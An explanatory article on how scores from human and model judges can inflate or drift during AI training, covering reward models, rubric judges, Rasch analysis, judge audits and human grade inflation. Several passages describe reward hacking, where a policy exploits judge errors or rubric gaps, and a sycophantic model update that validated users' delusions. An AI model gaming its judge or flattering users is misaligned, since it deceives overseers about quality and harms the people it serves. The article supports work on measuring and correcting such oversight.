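# Grade inflation and shifting category boundaries in scored AI oversight

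## What scored oversight is and how a category boundary can move

Scored oversight means supervising an AI system by marking its work. A judge puts each output into a category ("pass", "excellent", "4 out of 5"), and the marks feed into the system's training or into decisions about it, such as whether to release it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely on this practice because much of what they want from a model can't be checked against a correct answer. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code against tests, but a judge has to decide whether an explanation of a drug's side effects was clear, complete and suitably cautious. Training and later decisions then use the judge's mark as a substitute for the quality itself.

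In schools and universities, the share of top grades can rise without students knowing any more than before. An AI system's scores can inflate in the same way, without a matching improvement in quality. This inflation is harder to spot because training is designed to raise scores. Everyone involved expects them to go up, and a rise that reflects better quality looks much like one that doesn't.

### How scores train a model

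The model being trained is called the policy, because what matters here is how it responds to its inputs. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, and a judge gives that answer a numerical score, called the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards, then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

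Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces each adjustment to the product of two terms. One is the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more likely, and the other is a number for how good the answer was. If the number is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction. A training run repeats this over thousands or millions of batches of answers. Many developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise the model being trained for moving too far from it. No step in this process checks quality directly, so if the judge gives a bad answer a high number, that answer affects training just as a good answer with the same number would.

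*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular version of the algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores them all. Each answer's relative score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns almost nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that this is true no matter how many of the answers were wrong.

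### Who or what does the judging

The judge is whatever assigns the score. It can be a person, but during training it is usually another model, because people are too slow and expensive to score everything a policy writes.

One kind is the reward model, a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number in place of text. It learns from comparisons: two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the preferences through their difference. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

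1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. The scale has no fixed zero, and no score on it means "good enough" until somebody sets a threshold.

A developer can also skip the refitting, give an existing language model instructions, the question and the answer, and ask it for a mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of this language-model judge. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the training program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the reward. OpenAI offers similar "model graders" to customers who train its models further. Their settings include a range for the score and a field called "pass_threshold", which sets the category boundary between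 pass and fail.

The instructions may contain a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). An answer meets a pitfall item by avoiding the error it describes. The judge marks each item yes or no, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has one item of each kind, an answer that meets all but the important one earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark.

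Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect, but they split the fuzzy line between good enough and not good enough into many smaller fuzzy lines. For example, a judge checking whether an answer "mentions the risk of bleeding" must decide whether "may affect clotting" counts as a mention before answering yes or no.

### The boundary on paper and the boundary in use

A category boundary is the level of quality at which an output moves from one category to the next. A five-point scale has four such boundaries. Each exists in two forms, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between them.

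The written boundary is the one set out in the guidelines, rubric or settings file. The effective boundary is the level of quality at which the judge starts giving the higher mark in practice. Suppose the guidelines reserve a 5 for an answer "that a specialist would leave unchanged". If one rater gives a 5 to answers with a small omission and another withholds it over a clumsy sentence, they are applying different effective boundaries under the same guidelines. In educational measurement, severity is how much quality a judge demands for a given mark, and its opposite is leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the term to language models that mark essays, and treats them like a panel of examiners who may differ in severity and may drift.

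Finding the effective boundary requires fitting a statistical model of thresholds to the marks, because the guidelines don't show it. The boundary can also differ between answers. A judge that slightly overrates long answers will have a lower effective boundary for them than for short ones, even though the guidelines contain only one definition of a 5.

With a reward model, the boundary can move in practice while the written one stays the same, and the change can be especially hard to notice. Suppose a developer decides that any answer scoring above 2.0 passes, and later retrains the reward model on new comparisons. The new version might rank every pair of answers exactly as the old one did but score them all half a point higher, because the training doesn't penalize a uniform shift in scores. More answers would then pass, even though the written boundary is still 2.0.

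### Top marks double

In an invented example, a company is training a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 defined as above. In the first week, 20% of answers get a 5, and by the end of training, 40% do.

The favorable explanation is that the policy now writes more answers that a specialist would leave unchanged, so more of the work lies above an effective boundary that has not moved.

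The judge may instead have become more lenient, so that some answers that would have earned a 4 in the first week now earn a 5, although their quality hasn't changed. Organisational researchers met this problem decades ago in questionnaires that asked people to rate their workplace before and after some reform. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, used a distinction from earlier work between three kinds of change. Alpha change is real change in the thing rated. Beta change is a shift in the rater's own scale, so that identical behaviour gets a 2 the first time and a 3 the second. In gamma change, the rater redefines the criterion and comes to mean something else by "leadership" or, in the medicines case, by "complete". They considered before-and-after comparisons virtually meaningless after gamma change, unless the redefinition was the aim.

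A human rater can slide into leniency without anyone touching anything. A reward model with frozen parameters can't, because it performs the same calculation on the last day as on the first. For a machine judge to apply a new standard to the same answer, something in its set-up has to change: the prompt, the examples in it, the earlier answers that share its context, or the parameters themselves where developers keep training the judge alongside the policy. (Random variation between runs can change a single mark, but it does not by itself produce a lasting trend.)

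Gaming, also called reward hacking, can happen without any change in the judge. The policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors or the rubric's gaps. This requires no cunning. The policy tries many ways of answering, some happen to score better than they deserve, and training makes those more common. Lambert gives the examples of verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and of rare words whose repetition sets off a numerical quirk in a reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two routes. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet every listed criterion while the list omits something important, such as correctness in the parts it doesn't cover.

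Gaming and leniency are easy to confuse because both lead to weaker answers getting top marks. In the earlier example, the judge that overrates long answers has always had a lower boundary for them. If the policy shifts from short answers to long ones, the average quality of a 5 falls even though the judge hasn't changed, and anyone looking only at the marks would think the judge had become more lenient.

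The company may also have changed judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes automated research pipelines that replace their language-model reviewer whenever a newer version is released. The company may not know about the change. Many judges run on an outside provider's servers, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) notes that the provider can update the model or its instructions without announcing it, so the judge can change while its name stays the same.

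The judge can also become stricter. As training removes bad answers, a judge who sees few real failures may begin to treat small flaws as serious, so an answer that would have got a 4 in the first week gets a 3 in the last. Top marks then rise more slowly than the work improves, stay flat, or fall. A company may conclude that training has stalled when it is going well. In the medicines case, if the judge became stricter, the doubling would understate the improvement.

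### What hangs on the explanation

For training, gaming is the most damaging explanation, because each update then reinforces the wrong behaviour. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how this can pass unnoticed. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. Lambert recounts OpenAI's later explanation in *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook. The training had included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which overpowered the main signals. Offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but no test before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI shipped the update on 25 April and rolled it back on 28 April.

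Leniency causes harm in a different way, as a short GRPO calculation shows. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question about a blood thinner, and the judge raises its scores by one, then two, then three marks, up to a maximum score of 5.

| Judge | Marks | Relative scores in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 3, 4 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| One mark more lenient | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
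| Two marks more lenient | 4, 5, 5, 5 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| Three marks more lenient | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first extra mark doesn't affect training, because it raises every answer's score equally and GRPO uses only the differences between scores. With the second, the best answer can't rise past the maximum score and the two middling ones catch up, so the policy no longer learns to prefer it to them. The third makes all the scores equal, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Scores are saturated when nearly every output gets the same mark.

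Decisions that depend on a pass mark are much more sensitive to leniency. If a 4 counts as a pass, the original judge passes one of the four answers, while the slightly more lenient judge passes three of the same four. Leniency that has no effect on this training step therefore triples the pass rate. A company that had promised to release the model once half its answers passed would now release it.

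Mistaking the cause of a score change can do harm whether scores fall or rise. In Li's example, a team whose scores have dropped may roll back a healthy product because the judge changed, or ship a product that has really declined because somebody dismissed the alarm as "just the judge". If scores rise, the company in the medicines case could approve a model that has only learned to score well with the judge, or it could distrust a real improvement, tighten the standard and reject a better model. The cause also determines the repair. A lenient judge needs recalibrating, a gamed judge needs its errors or rubric fixed, and after a judge is replaced, the old and new scores need a common scale before anyone compares them.

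The company can't tell from the doubling alone which of these it is facing. The share of top marks is a count of the answers above a line, and it goes from 20 to 40 whether twenty more answers improve enough to cross the line or the line drops below them. The causes can also occur together. Mahmoud and colleagues assume that real improvement and exploited errors both grow as the training reward rises. The twenty extra 5s might be twelve better answers, five gamed ones and three that a more lenient judge marked up. The increase could also be the net result of thirty better answers and ten that a stricter judge now marks down.

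More data of the same kind doesn't help. Testing the policy on questions not used in training is the usual guard against memorisation, but it may not reveal gaming. As Lambert explains, a policy that games the judge really has improved at what the judge rewards, and that skill can carry over to new questions. If the same judge marks the new answers, top marks may double there too. The timing of the rise is weak evidence at best. A sudden jump suggests a new judge, but a new version of the policy can also cause one, and a slow climb fits improvement, gaming and a judge growing more lenient equally well. To narrow down the cause, the company needs marks it doesn't yet have, such as today's judge's marks for answers from the first week, or a more trusted judge's marks for today's answers.

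## Finding where a judge's boundaries lie before training starts

A company can show that its judge's boundaries have moved only if it knows where they were at the start. The standard tool for measuring this in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which J. M. Linacre published in 1989. It uses a table of marks to estimate how much each mark depends on the work, the criterion and the person marking. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI outputs and to the language models that judge them.

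### The many-facet Rasch model

The model describes a choice between two neighbouring marks. If P_k is the probability that a judge gives category k, and P_(k−1) the probability of the category just below it, then

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. At 0 the two marks are equally likely, and at +1 the higher mark is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. On the right, θ (theta) is the quality of the output, ρ (rho) is the judge's severity, and δ (delta) is the difficulty of the item. An item is a criterion such as accuracy or clarity, and some criteria are harder to score well on than others. The threshold of category k, τ_k (tau), is the extra quality needed to move up from k−1 to k.

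The two marks are equally likely when θ equals δ + ρ + τ_k, so that sum is the judge's effective boundary between them. The boundary is gradual, so an answer slightly above it gets the higher mark only a little more often than the lower one, while an answer far above it nearly always gets the higher one.

Severity enters the sum for every category, so a judge who is one logit more severe has every boundary one logit higher. A single boundary moves when only its own threshold changes, as with a rater who gives 1s to 4s like everybody else but rarely gives a 5. To capture that rater, the model needs a separate set of thresholds for each person, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) use such a version in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Their version also identifies raters who overuse the middle of the scale. These raters' thresholds lie far apart, so they give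 high or low marks only to very good or very bad outputs.

The two kinds of change affect the marks for an answer of quality 1 as follows, with difficulty and severity at zero and thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| One logit more lenient | 0% | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| Only the top threshold lower, by 1.43 | 0% | 5% | 37% | 37% | 21% |

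General leniency and a lower top threshold both raise the share of 5s from 6% to 21%, so tracking only top marks can't distinguish them. The other columns show the difference, because general leniency reduces the share of 3s, while a lower top threshold leaves equal shares of 3s and 4s. However, the original judge would produce exactly the same percentages as the middle row if the answer were one logit better.

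### One pass rate, two causes

The problem is easiest to see with a judge that only passes or fails answers. With difficulty and severity set to zero, the chance of a pass is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − τ)), where θ is the answer's quality and τ is the threshold. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve for preferences. With quality 0 and threshold 1, 27% of answers pass. The pass rate rises to 50% if training raises quality to 1, but also if quality stays at 0 and the threshold drops to 0, because either change makes the difference between quality and threshold zero.

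The formula contains only the difference between quality and threshold, so adding the same amount to both changes no prediction, no matter how many marks the company collects. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

Answers of known quality can show whether the judge's threshold has dropped or the new answers are better. Suppose the company has set aside 100 answers that specialists placed at quality 0, and the judge now marks them mixed in with the new ones. If 27 pass, the threshold is still 1 and the new answers are better. If 50 pass, the threshold has dropped to 0 and the new answers are no better. If 38 pass, the threshold has dropped to about 0.5 and half of the apparent improvement is real. Chance alone typically moves these counts by four or five, so 27 and 50 are easy to tell apart. With only 20 set-aside answers, the corresponding counts would be five or six and ten,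 and chance would move each by about two, making them harder to tell apart.

"Known" here means known on the specialists' scale, so if they graded generously, a severity of zero means generous grading too. Any Rasch analysis requires choosing where zero lies. Sunkavalli, for example, sets the severity of the human reference score to zero and measures every model judge relative to it.

The identification problem also occurs within a single week of marking. If one rater marks only policy A's outputs and another marks only policy B's, a higher average for B may come from the policy or from the rater. Raters therefore have to mark some of the same outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that even this fails if one group of raters marks a set of outputs that nobody outside the group marks.

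The statistical model was tested on scores that OpenAI released from its work on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. By raw average, the best language model was one trained on example summaries. After adjustment for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. One of those two had been scored by severe raters who avoided the ends of the scale.

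This result needs some caution because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each source separately, after a version with all the sources could not be estimated. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero, so the identification problem may have returned. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, but it does establish that the raters differed and that the ranking depends on how one allows for this.

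### Where model judges start out

Several audits have compared language-model judges' marks with human marks outside any training run, and many of the judges' boundaries were already far from the human ones.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to grade how well passages of text answered search queries, on a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The passages came from two public collections that human assessors had already graded. Depending on the model and collection, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. Some of that imbalance would appear even if the errors were random, because a passage that belongs at 0 can't be graded any lower. But the models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade and often called it slightly or moderately relevant, which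 is what a low boundary at the bottom of the scale would produce. The models' confidence did not reveal these errors, since the average probability they put on their own grade was about as high when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right.

Marks can also crowd together near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models mark the preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, each answer on its own. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some of the strongest judges also gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. A rejected answer can still be good, so the high averages don't prove that the judges were lenient. The ties are harder to justify, because depending on the judge, both answers got the same mark in 42% to 69% of pairs on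 a five-point scale and in 23% to 48% on the ten-point scale.

The marks also varied when the same request was repeated. Girrbach and colleagues asked for each mark ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's output. The most consistent judges gave their most common mark only 70% to 80% of the time, and others did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Sunkavalli ran the most thorough of these audits, and fixed its hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays by American students. Each judge marked each essay at least three times. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the most severe averaged 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread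 was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained human raters of each set differed by about 1%.

Eleven of the twelve judges graded the Brazilian essays more harshly than people did, and all twelve graded the English essays more harshly. Yu and colleagues found that judges were more lenient than people when grading relevance. Language models are therefore not always lenient graders, and a company can't correct its judge by subtracting a standard amount.

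Choosing a judge by its correlation with human marks, as is usual, would not have exposed any of this, because correlation ignores a constant offset. All twelve judges had correlations between .47 and .56. But an offset can change which essays pass. With the pass mark at 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human reference but failed under one severe judge. Sunkavalli then shifted that judge's marks by its average offset on 100 human-marked essays. Wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the line. The correction moves all the boundaries together, so it doesn't fix the judge's disagreements with people over particular essays. Averaging repeated marks doesn't fix them either, since it only makes the same biased mark steadier.

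Some boundaries seemed to be more misplaced than others. The judges appeared to score the weakest Brazilian essays too high and the strongest too low, but errors in the human reference scores can produce that pattern on their own. A second human rater allowed a fair check on the English essays, where the pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth.

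Sunkavalli also looked for halo, the tendency to let an overall impression colour the marks on separate criteria. A judge with strong halo has a lower boundary for accuracy when the prose is elegant. The planned analysis suggested that model judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared models on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. When Sunkavalli had both mark the same English essays on the same criteria, no model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. He treats the question as open. In his test, asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

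A starting measurement applies only to the judge version and rubric used to make it. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Asking for a single overall mark instead of five separate ones moved some judges' severity by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks. Rewording the English rubric changed which judges were strictest, though rewording the Portuguese one mostly didn't. The company in the medicines example therefore has to measure its own judge, with its own rubric, on its own kind of answer. That needn't cost much, as Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls to the judges came to about $460.

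### Comparing human and model raters on one scale

A judge's average offset from human raters doesn't show where on the scale they differ. Rasch analysis can show this by putting both on the same scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to hate speech, using 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, from the comment's sentiment up to whether it called for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, and estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine language models.

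All nine models were less severe than the median person, which on this scale of hatefulness means they flagged comments more readily. But the gap varied by question. When judging whether a comment was hate speech overall, every model was readier to flag it than its general severity predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were mostly more reluctant than predicted. The boundary also depended on whom a comment attacked. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

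Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the thresholds were in the right order. "Strongly agree" should require more hatefulness than "agree", but the models' thresholds were out of order on the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the category between them is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence item (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), so judges can agree closely even when their thresholds are out of order.

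Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and language models have trouble judging the same cases. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's marks on 1,600 news summaries and another to the marks 17 small open language models gave the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37, rising to 0.69 when only the expert humans and the larger models were included. They then measured difficulty by how far the marks for each summary and criterion fell from the Rasch model's predictions. On this measure the correlation was only 0.15, and it stayed close to zero for the experts and larger models. The most difficult criterion was faithfulness to the source for the language models and coherence for people.

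A company choosing which outputs to check by hand might skip the answers its specialists find easy to mark, but the model judge is erratic on many of them.

### The objection that raters aren't that regular

The standard Rasch model assumes that each rater's severity stays the same throughout the exercise and that all raters are equally consistent. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) argue that real raters often break both assumptions. Model judges are not equally consistent. In Sunkavalli's audit, the random variation in a judge's repeated marks was about six times as large for some judges as for others.

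Unequal consistency matters because it can be mistaken for a moved boundary. More flexible models multiply the gap between quality and boundary by a slope, which is steep for a consistent rater and shallow for an erratic one. In the pass/fail example the slope was 1. If it falls to 0.5 with the threshold unchanged, the pass rate for answers of quality 0 rises from 27% to 38%. Lowering the threshold by half a logit would have the same effect on these answers. For answers above the original threshold, however, the lower slope reduces the pass rate, while the lower threshold raises it.

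| Judge | Passes at quality 0 | Passes at quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 73% |
| Threshold lower by 0.5 | 38% | 82% |
| Half the slope | 38% | 62% |

A lenient judge passes more weak and strong answers alike, while an erratic one passes more weak answers and fewer strong ones. The set of answers whose quality is already known therefore has to include work from both sides of the boundary. If the set contains only weak answers, the two problems look the same, and the company may recalibrate a judge that is merely noisy.

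Earlier extensions of the Rasch model already let raters differ in consistency. Mignemi and colleagues add a separate bias for each pairing of rater and work, so a rater can be harsh on one essay and lenient on the next. When the marking order is recorded, their dynamic version also lets severity depend on the quality of the previous piece, and lets the slope rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire. They applied it to ratings of smells and of health professionals' performance, but nobody has shown how much it would change the assessment of an AI judge. Order effects mainly matter for human raters, or for a judge that sees several answers in one context.

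The more flexible model also needs more marks, because each added term has to be estimated from them. Some in the Rasch tradition would object on principle to adding terms. Sachdeva and Boudol hold that a poor fit is information about the raters or the items, and that an analyst should fix those rather than change the model. For model judges, a simpler method avoids much of the dispute. A company can have every judge mark every answer several times, which a human panel would not tolerate, and compare the averages. Sunkavalli's data fitted the Rasch model badly in places, but the raw averages put the judges in the same order of severity as the model did.

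### Setting the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models mark the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. On a measure of agreement that penalises offsets, the models' average mark was closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and furthest on 0–10 (0.805). The order varied by task, and 0–10 came out best on one set of open-ended questions. Every scale also allowed fractions, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers more than the number of categories. There is firmer evidence that marks can't be converted between scales by multiplication, because on open-ended tasks the same model often gave the same answer a different relative mark when only the scale changed.

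Girrbach and colleagues found a trade-off in adding more categories. Moving from five points to ten reduced ties for all 12 judges, but it raised both the share of pairs they put in the right order and the share they put in the wrong order. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, produces finer scores without more categories. If a judge puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9, the score is 8.4. This method matched or beat the plain ten-point mark for most of the judges they tested, though it failed completely for one that didn't follow the prompt.

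Sachdeva and Boudol recommend a pilot, in which the company fits the model to trial marks and merges any categories whose thresholds are out of order. The people who built the hate-speech collection had merged categories this way in their human ratings, cutting the genocide item from five answer options to two.

Each category that is kept needs a description, preferably with example answers from just above and just below its boundary. For coherence, OpenAI's instructions to its summary raters described only scores of 1, 4 and 7, so raters had to interpret the others themselves. A 7 was "perfectly clear", but the instructions didn't distinguish it from a 6. Most raters gave 7s freely and seldom used the lower scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the upper levels apart.

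The Angoff method, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is a procedure for setting a test's pass mark. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would succeed on each item. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. The method is easy to apply to a rubric. If a barely acceptable answer about a medicine would meet four criteria with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass mark is 2.7, so an answer has to meet at least three of them. The company then has a reason for the pass mark that doesn't depend on how well its current model does.

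The starting policy should rarely earn the top mark, so that its scores can still rise as it improves. For an answer at the top boundary, one more logit of quality raises the chance of getting the top mark rather than the one below from 50% to 73%. For an answer already three logits above the boundary, the same improvement raises that chance only from 95% to 98%, a change that a company would hardly notice and training could hardly use. But a pilot can't locate a boundary unless some of its answers fall near it. If the policy can't yet write an answer that deserves a 5, specialists will have to write some for the pilot.

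## Why standards slip when marks have consequences for the people who give them

A pilot measures a rater's boundaries when little depends on the marks. Later, a low mark may lead to somebody losing a job, delay a release or start an argument. If raters bear some of these consequences, they have a reason to give higher marks. The evidence that people give higher marks for this reason comes from outside AI, and the most detailed evidence concerns a university and an online labour market.

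### Harvard's A grades

Claybaugh (2025), in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, reports that As made up 24% of all grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Harvard's guidelines reserve an A for work of exceptional quality, and Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, doubts that three-fifths of the work is that good. With grades so crowded at the top of the scale, the 2025 cutoff for the highest honours was an average of 3.989 out of 4. A student who takes 32 courses can meet that cutoff with one A-minus, worth 3.67, but not with two.

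Claybaugh blames incentives more than carelessness. Instructors compete for students because full courses guarantee teaching jobs for graduate students and sometimes bring the department new posts. They also know that students will compare their grading with their colleagues', and nobody wants to be the outlier. The chair of Harvard's grading committee later called this a collective-action problem that everyone saw but no instructor could fix alone, according to the university's announcement *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*.

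Students also rate their instructors. Harvard made these evaluations compulsory and more formal in 2008, and instructors without tenure fear that low scores will damage their careers. A Harvard analysis found that grades predict evaluation scores only slightly and that workload doesn't predict them at all. But instructors believe that grades and workload matter more than this, and that belief affects how they grade.

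The College added to the pressure by urging instructors, for about a decade, to remember that students might be poorly prepared, stressed or having difficulties at home. Many instructors responded by relaxing requirements and raising grades, particularly during the year of remote teaching. Students and some of their advisers also argued over grades. About half of the instructors Claybaugh's office surveyed said they could not give the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. One described the "burdensome material preparation and rhetorical positioning" that honest grading required.

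Part of the rise looks like what Bedeian and colleagues called gamma change, in which the criterion changes meaning. Many instructors replaced large exams with frequent small assignments, and several found that the assignments were better at rewarding effort than at measuring performance. Some instructors gave an A to anyone who completed all the work. Almost all the students in the survey described grades as a reward for effort, and only one mentioned mastering the material.

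Claybaugh's account describes the pressures better than it shows how much each contributed. It rests largely on surveys and conversations, and the timing fits some causes better than others. Grades rose only slowly in the early 2010s, soon after the evaluations changed. They rose faster in the late 2010s and jumped again in the year of remote teaching, when the College was urging leniency. She also doesn't compare student work from 2005 with work from 2025, so some of the extra As may be deserved. Students reported spending 6.30 hours on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, and many instructors had redesigned their courses to improve learning. But instructors who had just arrived from elsewhere were surprised at how leniently Harvard graded.

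The best evidence that standards had slipped is how quickly grades came down. The share of As fell from 60.2% over a full year to 53.4% in autumn 2025, the term in which the report appeared, according to an email from Claybaugh that the student newspaper obtained and Fox News described. Comparing a year with a single term is inexact, but students' work is unlikely to have got that much worse in a few months. Some instructors said their evaluation scores had dropped, and Claybaugh assured them that reviews of their teaching would also consider a course's difficulty and its median grade. Yale once circulated grade data to its instructors, but grades there stayed high. Harvard's faculty has since voted to cap A grades.

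### Splitting a rise in ratings

In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden could go further than Claybaugh because they had a second record of what the raters thought. They studied an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry, then rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces they had data on.

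Employers may have been getting better work, since the platform had improved its matching and poor freelancers may have left. To separate better work from inflation, Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of the same employers' satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. If both measures rise together, employers are probably happier, but if only the stars rise, employers are giving more stars for the same satisfaction.

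One such measure was employers' confidential feedback. For a time the platform asked them whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% still gave at least four stars. Employers almost never gave a good private answer and a bad public rating. From June 2014 the platform asked for a confidential score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average confidential score fell, while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly.

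The other measure was the wording of the reviews, which employers have less reason to soften because the platform doesn't average it and freelancers can't easily dispute its tone. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. Average stars rose from 3.96 in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, a gain of 0.90. By the early standard, the wording of the 2016 reviews would have earned 4.25. Warmer reviews account for 0.29 of the gain, and the other 0.61, or 67.7% by their calculation, is inflation.

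Individual phrases changed their value too. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The 67.7% estimate is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at "at least 35-45%", and the abstract of the published version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), attributes "much of" the increase to inflation without giving a number. Filippas and colleagues consider their method cautious because wording can inflate too. If employers now write "great" where they once wrote "good", the program counts some inflation as satisfaction.

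But the method can also err in the other direction. Words are a rough guide to satisfaction, so a program that predicts stars from them tends to stay near the average it learned. If the work had really improved, the predicted stars would have risen less than the actual stars even if standards had not changed. The confidential scores are better evidence on this point because they fell while public ratings rose, but they cover only nine months.

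### Does the cost of a bad rating feed on itself?

Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by what they call reflected costs. A bad rating reduces a freelancer's future work, and some of that harm comes back to the employer as guilt, complaints or a refusal to cooperate. The researchers suggest that as ratings rise, a given number of stars does more harm, so employers become more reluctant to give it and ratings rise further. A four-star rating was above the platform's average in early 2007 and far below it by 2016.

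Their mathematical model is simpler and behaves differently. Freelancers are either good or weak, and employers can give only a good or a bad rating. The next employer sees the latest rating and pays according to the quality it suggests, so a bad rating lowers the freelancer's wage by an amount Δw. Employer i feels a fraction c_i of that loss, and gets a benefit b from telling the truth. After bad work, the employer gives a false good rating if

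c_i Δw ≥ b

The size of the wage loss depends on how honest other employers are:

Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Here θ is the share of freelancers who are good, q_H and q_L are the chances that good and weak freelancers produce satisfactory work, k is the overall chance of bad work, and p is the share of employers who report bad work honestly.

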